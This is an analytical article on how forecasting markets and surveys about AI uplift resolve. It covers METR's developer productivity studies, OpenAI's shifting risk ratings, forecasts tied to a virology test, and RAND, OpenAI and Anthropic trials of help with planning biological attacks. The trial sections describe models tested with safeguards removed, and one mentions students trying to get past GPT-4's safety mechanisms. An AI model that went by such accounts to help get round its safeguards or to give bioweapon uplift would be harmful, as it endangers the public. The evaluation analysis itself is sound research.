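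If a missing report leads to N/A, the trader gets the money back in that case, and the expected profit is

a(1 − q) − bq = a − (a + b)q

The trader breaks even at q = a/(a + b), the probability of a "yes" given that a report appears. If a missing report leads to "no", the expected profit is

a(1 − q) − (b + c)q = a − q

and the break-even price is simply *a*. The April price of 63% shows how far apart the two can be, if traders expected the creator to follow the N/A rule:

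| Chance that a similar report appears | Price with N/A | Price with a default "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 57% |
| 50% | 63% | 32% |
| 20% | 63% | 13% |

If a market resolves to "no" by default, people can profit from knowing publication schedules. Someone who learned that the results of every relevant trial would come out in 2026 could make money betting on "no" without any view about AI. The price would also fall gradually as the deadline approached with no report.

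Under the N/A rule, that knowledge is worth nothing, and traders can concentrate on what a report would find. But they have less reason to bother, because their expected profit is the gap between their estimate and the price, multiplied by the chance that a report appears. A trader who thinks the price is ten points too low and sees a 20% chance of a report expects to gain only two points per share, and has to leave the money in the market until the deadline.

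The N/A rule also makes the forecast conditional on publication, and reports published quickly may not be typical. Anthropic published its small planning trial along with the model, while the much larger Active Site trial took months to appear. If quick developer trials tend to find more uplift than slow independent ones, a well-informed market price under this rule will be higher than the chance that a thorough study would find uplift.

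Traders also have more at stake in an argument over the word "similar" under a default "no" than under the N/A rule. Suppose a trader has bought a "yes" share at 60 cents and a report with a strongly positive result appears. If the creator accepts the report as similar, the trader gains 40 cents. If not, the trader gets a refund under the N/A rule but loses 60 cents under a default "no". The creator's decision therefore makes a difference of 40 cents a share under the N/A rule and a dollar under a default "no".

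Traders may also doubt that the creator will follow the N/A rule and cancel the market if no report appears. If they think the creator will resolve "no" instead with probability *d*, the break-even price becomes *a*/(*a* + *b* + *dc*). With a 30% chance of a positive report (*a*), a 20% chance of a negative one (*b*) and a 50% chance of none (*c*), the price is 60% if traders are sure the creator will cancel, 30% if they are sure of a "no", and 40% if they think the two are equally likely.

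## A market on METR's second developer study

Manifold's *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers* is an unusually well-documented market on an uplift study, though it concerns software developers rather than attackers. Its traders were betting on a single expected study from METR, whereas traders in the pandemic market did not know whether a suitable report would ever appear. METR published its results five months before the deadline, but it was still unclear how the market should resolve because the repeat study was no longer comparable with the first.

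### The first study and the bet on the second

METR collected the data for its first developer study between February and June 2025. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

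Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR published this result in July 2025, weeks after collecting the last data, so publication lag was hardly a problem.

The market offered seven ranges for the equivalent figure in the second study, from "below -5%" (a speed-up) to "above +20%" (a slowdown). Its creator wanted an "apples-to-apples" comparison with the +19% and hoped METR would officially provide a percentage that allowed one. The market would resolve N/A if METR did not, or if no second study came out before 1 August 2026.

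In November 2025 a commenter pointed out that the second study had a different mix of developers, and that METR might report one result for the new group and another for a subset resembling the original one. The market's creator replied that the subset's result should decide the market if METR was comfortable making the comparison. If METR reported a result only for the full new group, the market would resolve N/A.

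Metaculus' *How much will using AI add to (or subtract from) the time* (2025) covered the same study but was scheduled to resolve on 1 May. If METR had published its results ten weeks later, they would have missed that date but still come out almost three months before the Manifold market's deadline.

### Two estimates in two ranges

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 24 February. The data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first study, and the other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

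| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval | Market range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | +15% to +20% |
| Second study, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | Below −5% |
| Second study, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | −5% to 0% |

When METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", it meant that tasks took 18% less time, though a negative speedup would literally be a slowdown. This is also not quite an 18% gain in productivity, because someone who needs 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in an hour (1/0.82 is about 1.22). *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog commentary, objected to posts announcing an 18% productivity boost on the more basic ground that METR did not present the number as a reliable finding.

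Each of the second study's intervals overlaps four of the market's seven ranges. If they are 95% intervals, the gap between the estimates for returning and new developers is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Even so, the market would resolve differently depending on which group is used. METR gave no combined figure, but weighting the two estimates by the number of developers gives about −6.5%, which is just inside the lowest range.

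Even for the returning developers, the comparison with the first study is inexact, because only ten of the original 16 came back and the +19% describes all 16. Recalculating the first study's result for those ten alone would give a closer comparison.

### Why developers would not work without AI

In both studies, developers chose and described their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. This order stops them from steering easy tasks into one condition, but they can still leave tasks out of the study.

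By late 2025 many developers were using agents, AI systems that can work through a programming task largely on their own. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other developers did not join the study because they would have had to do about half of the work without AI.

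A small amount of withheld work could have changed the market's answer. Suppose AI saves a fraction *s* of the time on submitted tasks and a larger fraction *w* on withheld ones, and the withheld tasks make up a share *f* of all the work, measured by the time it would take without AI. The true saving is

(1 − f)s + fw

For the new developers, *s* was 4%. If AI would have halved the time on withheld tasks, withholding just over 2% of the work would put the true saving above 5%, in a different range. Withholding 20% would put it at about 13%.

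METR also cut the pay it offered, from $150 an hour in the first study to $50 in the second. It thought that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that the lower pay probably contributed. Because both changed between the studies, the results can't show how much each one mattered.

Withheld tasks limit what the study describes, but the comparison among submitted tasks is still fair. Unfinished tasks can bias that comparison. Some developers were less likely to complete a submitted task when they could not use AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. If developers tend to give up on the longest tasks, work without AI will look faster than it is, and the study will understate how much AI helps. Time measurements were also unreliable for developers who used agents, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

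METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the real speed-up, although selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the new data suggested "material acceleration" from recent models and that the trial method was "now unreliable". These statements are compatible because the data can be decent evidence that AI had started to help without reliably showing how much.

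### How the market should have resolved

| Reading of the rules | Resolution |
|---|---|
| The returning developers are the comparable subset | Below −5% |
| The new developers' figure counts | −5% to 0% |
| METR was not comfortable with the comparison | N/A |
| The update was not a "study", and no other appeared by 1 August | N/A |

The second reading is the weakest, because the clarification had already ruled out relying on the new group alone. The case for "below −5%" is better. METR put the returning developers' −18% next to the original +19%, in the same units, and these developers had taken part in the original study. The likely bias also supports this answer, because correcting an understated speed-up would move the figure further below −5%.

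But the creator had made the answer depend on METR's confidence in the comparison, and METR expressed very little. It called its central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect on these developers and described the data as only very weak evidence about the size of any change since early 2025. Pay and the selection of tasks had also changed between the studies, so it is hard to defend calling the comparison "apples-to-apples". N/A is therefore a slightly better answer.

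The clarification dealt with a subset that METR was willing to compare and with a report that had no subset. METR instead published a subset result and warned readers not to trust it, which the clarification did not quite cover. A successor clause, stating in advance what happens if the source changes its method, could have covered this.

The creator's actual decision is unclear. The market was still open on 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the update, perhaps because a fuller study could still have appeared before August. Prices had barely changed after the results. "Below −5%" stood at 39% in Manifold's mid-December figures and at 35% in April, when the five ranges at or above zero had a combined 52%. Neither of METR's estimates fell in any of those five ranges. Since an N/A would return everyone's money, the April prices make sense only if traders expected a different study to decide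 the market or had not read this one. The second explanation is quite plausible because the market had 13 traders and used play money.

### What METR did instead

METR does not appear to have repeated the developer trial since. Its *Notes*, a running list of smaller research updates, included no such trial by mid-November 2026, and its front page still featured the early-2025 study in early December.

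METR has tried other methods. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Surveys need no control group, but participants in the first developer study had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence from inside the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered especially informative from the public version, so outsiders would struggle to check a market resolution based on the report.

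The closest thing to a new trial is a pilot that METR published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

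This design avoids the recruitment problem because nobody has to work without AI. However, most forecasting questions define uplift as a comparison with no AI, which the pilot did not measure. To convert the 1.8 into that comparison, researchers would have to multiply it by the speed-up from Opus 4.6 on the same task, and measuring that speed-up would require a control group working without AI. The pilot therefore could not have settled the Manifold market even if it had come out before August.

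### Control groups in biology and cyber trials

Researchers who study novices have several advantages over METR. The Active Site laboratory trial, reported by Hong and colleagues, lacked most of the features that caused problems in the developer study.

| | Second developer study | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| What chance assigned | Each task | Each person |
| Who chose the tasks | The developers | The researchers |
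| What controls gave up | AI on part of their normal work | AI for unfamiliar work, mostly in four-hour sessions |
| Unfinished work | Sometimes left no completion time to compare | Counted as failure |

Active Site supplied the computers and phones, which made its block on AI easier to enforce. Participants could not withhold tasks that AI would have made easy. Attendance was also similar in the two groups, with 64 of 76 controls and 64 of 77 people in the AI group meeting the requirement. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, which probably helped keep them attending.

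Between the second week and the eighth, however, developers in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less convinced that it did. In a longer trial, or one with better models, more of the control group might decide that they were wasting their time.

Blocking AI on site cannot make people enrol, either. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment. If heavy AI users increasingly refuse, the two groups will still be comparable with each other, but the result will describe people who are relatively content to work without AI. Similarly, METR noted that randomizing developers instead of tasks would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but more developers would refuse to join.

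People who do enrol may also have come to depend on AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. A control group of regular AI users might therefore perform worse than one that had never used AI, which would make uplift look larger, the opposite of the likely bias in METR's study.

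Active Site gave all its participants four hours of AI training before assigning them to groups, so its controls had also used AI and then lost access to it. It is unknown whether any effect of this would last through eight weeks of laboratory work. If it did, it would have favoured the AI group, so it cannot explain why the trial found no clear gain on its main outcome.

The right control group depends on the question's purpose. To estimate how much AI has added to what people could do before it existed, researchers need controls who have not come to rely on it. Someone deciding whether to cut off would-be attackers' access to AI needs to know how people perform after losing it, so regular AI users working without their usual tools are the better comparison.

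Cyber trials can use the same methods, since researchers can set up a practice network and give everyone the same targets. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial of penetration testing, breaking into a computer system with its owner's permission. The researchers openly recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to use an AI coding tool. The other could not use any language model. Each participant received 1,000 yuan on completing the study, so some people were evidently still willing in 2026 to risk being assigned to the group without AI.

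Trials with experts are more likely to run into METR's problem. The organiser who wrote for METR about the Active Site trial expects expert teams to be harder to recruit than novices, even apart from their attachment to AI. A professional security tester who uses agents every day has much the same reasons to refuse as METR's developers had. A fixed task and a locked-down computer would prevent the tester from holding back work or secretly using AI, but the researchers would still have to pay enough, or keep the trial short enough, for the tester to accept working without AI.

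## Two forecasting surveys overtaken during 2025

To avoid waiting for a trial, a question writer can ask about a developer's own risk rating, which usually appears on the day a model comes out. This removes most of the publication lag, but the answer then depends on a scale that the company can change at any time. OpenAI changed its scale in April 2025, a few months after hundreds of people had forecast its ratings for the end of the year. The same month, an OpenAI model scored well enough on a virology test to meet a condition in a separate survey, whose forecasts were still unpublished.

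### Forecasting OpenAI's risk ratings

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Four of the questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy under which the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. For each area, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a higher rating than that of its o1-preview model by the end of 2025. The questions used "pre-mitigation" ratings, which describe a model before the developer adds safeguards.

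| Risk area | o1-preview's rating | Rating needed for "yes" | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | N/A |

Epoch AI's review of the survey's results gives the starting ratings in the table, but Binksmith and colleagues list o1-preview as low on CBRN and medium on cybersecurity. OpenAI's o1 system card matches Epoch AI's ratings, so Binksmith and colleagues seem to have swapped the two. Their own questions also suggest a swap, since a medium rating on cybersecurity could not have exceeded a starting rating of medium. The difference affects how the 30% looks in hindsight, because high is one step up from medium but two from low.

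In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Two of the survey's questions were already settled, because OpenAI had rated Deep Research, its research agent, medium on cybersecurity and o3-mini medium on model autonomy. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the other two would resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI no longer rated persuasion and now tracked CBRN differently.

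The persuasion question resolved as N/A, so nobody can say whether 40% was a good forecast. The CBRN question resolved as "yes". Between May and the end of the year, OpenAI began treating new models as high on the new scale. Eli Lifland, who had co-written the May announcement, was in charge of resolution decisions, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Which model justified the "yes"

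Counting those ratings requires treating the two scales as equivalent. Under the old definition, quoted by Epoch AI, a model was rated high if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or help enough that anyone with basic training in a relevant field could create a CBRN threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the new threshold as a model that "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

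The old test for novices and the new threshold are similar, so a model that clearly passed the new one would probably also have earned a high rating before April. It is less certain that a model with a high rating under the old system would pass the new threshold, because the old category also covered radiological and nuclear threats and new threats developed by experts. Resolving the question "yes" on the new scale was therefore safer than resolving it "no" would have been.

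Three OpenAI models could have justified the "yes":

| Model | Release | Case for "yes" | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as high | OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that it met the threshold |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI added enhanced safeguards | Safeguards alone don't show what tests found |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Epoch AI thought it met the old definition | The question depended on OpenAI's report |

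Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, was the first product OpenAI had classed as high for biological risk. If that rating counts, the answer had been yes since 17 July, regardless of later models. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists GPT-5 alongside ChatGPT agent among models that companies released with extra protection.

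Epoch AI instead credits GPT-5.2, which it says "seems to have met this bar". But Epoch AI was judging what the model could do, and under the question's wording GPT-5.2 could justify a "yes" only if OpenAI had reported a rating of high for it by 31 December.

It is doubtful whether ChatGPT agent's rating was a "pre-mitigation score", although the "pre-mitigation" part mostly fits. OpenAI said it had tried several ways of drawing out the model's abilities, including extra training to make a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests. It described the safeguards separately, as a consequence of the rating. The rating therefore concerned what the model could do without safeguards, as the old pre-mitigation ratings had.

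The word "score" is harder to satisfy. OpenAI wrote that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" as a precaution, but it also said it lacked definitive evidence, so it did not quite report that the model was high. Arguably the
 decision still counts, since the old ratings were also OpenAI's judgements and the question concerned what the company reported, whatever its reasons. But given the missing evidence and the change of scale, N/A fits the wording better. "Yes" fits the question's purpose better if the purpose was to find out whether OpenAI would become worried enough to act.

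The choice of resolution greatly affects how good the forecast looks. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.49 if the question resolves yes, 0.09 if it resolves no, and none if it resolves N/A.

Epoch AI concluded from the "yes" that forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create these threats, but a precautionary rating is weak evidence for that. In July, OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence of such help, and the Active Site trial that began a few weeks earlier found no clear gain in novices' completion of its core laboratory tasks. The respondents did underestimate how soon OpenAI would activate its stronger safeguards, but that is a different mistake. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision about Claude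 Opus 4 in May, also without firm evidence.

Forecasters on Metaculus faced the same uncertainty. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) copied the survey's CBRN question. Its community forecast was 40% at an early stage, with nine forecasters, and later 10%. The forecast may combine some forecasters' doubt that any model would reach high in time with others' doubt that a rating on the new scale would count.

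A new question written for the new scale had the same problem. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) opened on 1 July, 16 days before ChatGPT agent came out. Its only forecaster predicted 14 April 2026 for high. Whoever resolves the question will have to decide whether a model that OpenAI "treats as" high has "achieved" high.

### Scores that nobody had measured

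The survey also included questions about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. One question was about RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering problems. Each problem is scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Respondents forecast the best average score on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks" by 31 December 2025. The best score when the survey ran was 0.61, and the median forecast was 1.1.

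The organisers resolved the question at 1.13, almost exactly as forecast, but that figure came from Gemini 3 Pro's results on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. Both were available before the deadline, GPT-5.2 by only a few weeks.

The missing tasks could have changed the answer a good deal. If *m* is the average score Gemini 3 Pro would have had on those two, its average on all seven would be

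(5 × 1.13 + 2m) / 7

If Gemini 3 Pro had made no progress on the two missing tasks, its overall average would have been 0.81. The survey's background material estimated the maximum possible score on each task, and the two highest estimates were 2.53 and 2.51. If those were the missing tasks and Gemini 3 Pro had reached both maximums, its average would have been 1.53. Neither extreme is likely, but a much smaller difference would have changed the answer to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, which copied the question and divided the scores into ranges. The 1.13 falls between 1.0 and 1.2, but an average on the missing tasks below about 0.68, or at least 1.38, would have put the seven-task score in a different range.

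The Manifold rules made AI Digest the source, so the answer could be lower than the best score existing models could have achieved. The survey's phrase "achieved by December 31st" also leaves it unclear whether a January test of a model released in December would count.

Signs of this trouble appeared well before the deadline. In their May update, Binksmith and colleagues listed o4-mini as the best performer so far, also on five tasks, with a score they had read by eye from a METR graph. They could have announced then how they would treat an incomplete set of tasks.

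Other benchmark questions had problems at the start of the survey as well as at the end. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the leaderboard figures from AI Futures Project imply that 138 people had forecast before the announcement and 275 afterwards. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the 24% that o3 had reportedly scored by the end of 2024. The two groups had such different information that their combined median is hard to interpret.

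The o3 figure came from OpenAI's own tests, but the organisers resolved the question using Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's highest score was about 18.7%. A change of tester can therefore look like a change in the model, even when the benchmark's name stays the same.

On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, respondents read that the best score was 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1, but the organisers didn't know about it. The median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%, so the outdated starting point may explain part of the error. In July, during the forecast period, an update changed most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. This makes the later scores hard to compare with the 24.5% that respondents started from. Epoch AI also raised the final OSWorld figure from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review.

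### A virology test passed before the forecasts came out

The biorisk study had clearer measurements but worse timing. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The participants then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached various levels of ability.

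In July, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.

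The dates were as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Experts and generalists make their forecasts |
| April 2025 | SecureBio publishes results showing that AI beats individual virologists; date of the o3 performance later compared with the top team |
| After the forecasts, by July 2025 | Researchers test teams of virologists for comparison |
| July 2025 | Williams and colleagues publish the forecasts and the team comparison |

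The survey's condition concerned AI's performance against a team of virologists, not against individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* compares o3 with the best of five teams. The researchers ran this comparison only after seeing how much importance the experts gave it. Since o3's performance dates from April, AI had met the condition by then, but nobody could confirm this until the researchers had tested the teams.

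AI may even have met the threshold while people were still making forecasts, because OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024. The announced version may have differed from the one the researchers tested, so the announcement date can't settle the point. The threshold is also slightly ambiguous. The institute's summary says in one place that AI "can already match" the top team, but elsewhere describes the forecasts as being about when AI would outperform it. A score equal to the team's would meet only the first version.

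The forecasters didn't know that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the forecasting study, was testing AI systems for this ability, according to a TIME article reposted by WISH Pittsburgh. Keeping the results from them made their forecasts a fair test of foresight, but it also meant that their expectation of a date after 2030 was outdated when readers first saw it.

### Using a forecast after its condition is met

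On a simple reading, anyone who picked up the study in July should have replaced 0.3% with 1.5%. Probability theory explains why the two figures can be so far apart. Suppose one forecaster held both. If *p* is that person's probability that AI will meet the condition and *r* is the risk, in percent, if it does not, then

0.3 = 1.5p + r(1 − p)

Because *r* can't be negative, *p* can be at most 20%. If *p* is 10%, *r* is about 0.17%. The 0.3% estimate therefore already included a small chance that AI would pass the test, and a forecaster who learned that it had passed should raise the estimate to 1.5%. The real figures are medians and may come from different people, so the equation is only a guide to how one person's estimates should fit together.

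Making the replacement automatically could overstate the risk. The experts were imagining a test in the first quarter of 2026, although most thought success so early unlikely. Some may have assumed that an AI able to pass would also have made surprising progress in other ways. If o3 passed without that wider progress, the test may have been easier for AI than they had supposed, and the risk would then rise by less than the survey implies.

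The test also measures how well a model answers questions alone, so passing it does not demonstrate uplift. The forecasters in this study underestimated how soon a model would do well on written questions. Epoch AI nevertheless cites a study, apparently this one, as showing that experts and generalist forecasters drastically underestimated uplift.

Another of the study's conditions was much closer to uplift: AI enabling half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The experts estimated an annual risk of 1.25% under that condition, similar to their estimate for success on a written test. Only the written-test condition had been met. Parry and colleagues reported that most respondents to the institute's later survey slightly lowered their risk forecasts for 2028 after seeing the Active Site results.

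The study's findings about precautions depend less on the date of the virology result. The experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen orders and customers. That comparison was still useful to policymakers in July, but it concerns the influenza condition, so it doesn't show how much the same measures would reduce the 1.5% estimate.

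Waiting until 2029 will not show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better estimate, because a year without such an epidemic is almost equally likely under both (99.7% and 98.5%). The forecast of when AI would match the virologists is easier to judge, and it was wrong by about five years or more.

Rules in the question for a replacement scale and for precautionary ratings could have prevented much of the trouble with OpenAI's ratings. The virology condition was already clear enough to check, but publishing the forecasts in March would have given readers a few weeks with them before SecureBio's results appeared. AI Digest's forecasts had a similar delay. By the time Binksmith and colleagues summarised them on 8 May, OpenAI's ratings had already settled the questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy.

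## Trials of test versions with different safeguards

A developer can publish a trial on the day a model comes out by testing an earlier checkpoint. Developers often remove the safeguards too, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The public cannot use the version tested. Such a trial therefore measures capability (what a model could enable without safeguards) rather than public access (what an ordinary user gets from the product on sale).

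The two studies behind the pandemic-agents market, both published in January 2024, differed on exactly this point.

### RAND and OpenAI in early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND study in which twelve teams of three researchers had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a fictional biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models, which RAND called LLM A and LLM B.

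Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. RAND multiplied the two average scores and took the square root, so a plan that was strong on one measure and weak on the other got a low overall score. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. This gap could easily be due to chance (P = 0.64), and a trial of this size could detect only differences of about one point or more. Mouton and colleagues estimated that confirming a gap of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. The required sample usually grows with the inverse square of the effect, so 20 times is probably closer.

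Both models had their guardrails on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users said they returned to ordinary web searches as a result. LLM B discussed the subject more readily, but its guardrails and the need to check its answers slowed its users down. Team make-up seemed to matter more than either model. An extra team of people experienced with language models produced the highest-scoring plan, and their chat logs suggested that they earned the biology score mainly by reading published papers carefully.

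RAND found that two models with guardrails gave the teams in its study no detectable help in planning a biological attack. Its conclusion that such planning was beyond the capability of the models available in summer 2023 is too broad, because a model that refuses to answer may be able to answer without its guardrails, and RAND acknowledged that it had not examined models without them. RAND left the models unnamed to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one product, so its result cannot resolve a question about a specific model.

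OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a trial with 50 biology experts, all with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five written research tasks, in a session of up to five hours. Specialists who did not know which participants had used AI graded the answers.

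The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, equivalent to gpt-4-0613 in OpenAI's API.

| Group | Model | Safeguards | Change in score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's teams | Two unnamed models | On | −0.22 on a 9-point scale |
| OpenAI's students | Standard GPT-4 | On | +0.25 on a 10-point scale |
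| OpenAI's experts | Research-only GPT-4 | Trained refusals removed | +0.88 on a 10-point scale |

The OpenAI figures are for accuracy. None of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for multiple outcomes, although OpenAI noted that the accuracy gain would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome tested.

Differences in safeguards may partly explain why GPT-4 appeared to help experts more than students. The students used the standard model, while the experts used a research-only version. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. Students also spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get past the safety mechanisms. To separate the effect of expertise from that of safeguards, OpenAI would also have needed to test experts with the standard model and students with the research-only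 one.

OpenAI warned that people using public models might not see the gain that the experts had. The students' result reflects public access more closely, but not exactly, because OpenAI had turned off browsing and data analysis for security reasons.

Only OpenAI's expert group tested a model at close to full capability, and it had the largest gain of the three groups. News reports and markets have tended to treat the two studies as giving the same answer, "no significant uplift", to the same question. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that RAND's findings and those of another recent experiment "should not be considered conclusive".

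### Anthropic's trials and their ratios

The trial of Claude Opus 4 that found a 2.53-fold gain on planning tested the model's capability. Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. The AI group used Claude without its safeguards but with its research tool and a mode that lets it reason for longer before answering. Anthropic then released Opus 4 to the public with stronger protections than it had used before.

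This complicates the case for resolving the pandemic-agents market "yes". If "access" meant what people could get from products on sale, the trial did not measure it. But the experts in OpenAI's study had also used an unrestricted model, and the market's creator had accepted that study as a reference point. "Yes" is still defensible, but the case for it is weaker than it would be on the scores alone.

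Another group in the same trial had access to an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final model. That group's 1.70-fold gain may therefore understate even the final Sonnet 4's capability.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a 1.97-fold gain for Claude Opus 4.5. Next to the earlier 2.53, this looks like a decline, but the two trials had little in common:

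| | Opus 4 planning trial | Opus 4.5 virology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices | PhD-level experts |
| Task | Draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus |
| Control group | Basic internet resources | Internet only |
| Time | Up to two days | Four days |
| Version tested | Safeguards removed | Earlier snapshot without refusals |
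| Average score with AI | 63% | 67% |
| Ratio to control | 2.53 | 1.97 |

Anthropic had also given the virology task to people using two older models, and the ratio on that task went up. The control scores below are calculated from the published averages and ratios.

| Model | Score with AI | Control score | Ratio | Gain in points | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 31% | 1.32 | 10 | 9.6 |
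| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 1.82 | 22 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 1.97 | 33 | 5.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was more helpful than Opus 4 on the one task that people did with both models. Someone who compared only the headline ratios would conclude that it was less helpful.

Even this comparison is flawed because the Opus 4 groups had two days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four. The extra time probably helped people with and without AI, so Anthropic rightly compared each AI group with its own controls. That choice affects the result, since dividing the Opus 4.5 group's score by the Opus 4 trial's control score would give 2.44.

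Before the trial, Anthropic had said that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of growing capability. Opus 4.5's ratio was just below 2, and an average score about one point higher would have raised it above 2. A forecasting question with a threshold of "twofold uplift" would have resolved "no" by the same margin.

The control group's score also limits how large the ratio can be. If no score can exceed 100%, a control score of 25% allows a ratio of at most 4, and a control score of 34% allows just under 3. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's fivefold threshold for the Opus 4 trial would have required an average score of 125%, though Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Without the model, experts score higher than novices on the same task, so the largest possible ratio is smaller in a trial with experts, however good the model is.

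The grading scheme can also change. Deloitte updated its rubric for the planning trial, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 under the new one. Its ratio on the virology task was 1.32, so "Anthropic's uplift figure" is ambiguous even for one model.

The Opus 4.5 trial used an earlier snapshot because trials with people take longer than automated tests. Anthropic ran the automated tests on several snapshots, including the final one, and concluded that the earlier snapshot performed as well as the released model. These test results are reasonable evidence that the two versions knew roughly the same things, but weaker evidence that they were equally good at explaining a protocol to a person over four days.

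### Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic ran two human trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. The participants were PhD-level biologists, and the controls had only the internet. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card's risk tests, reports that people using Mythos Preview on the virology task averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5.

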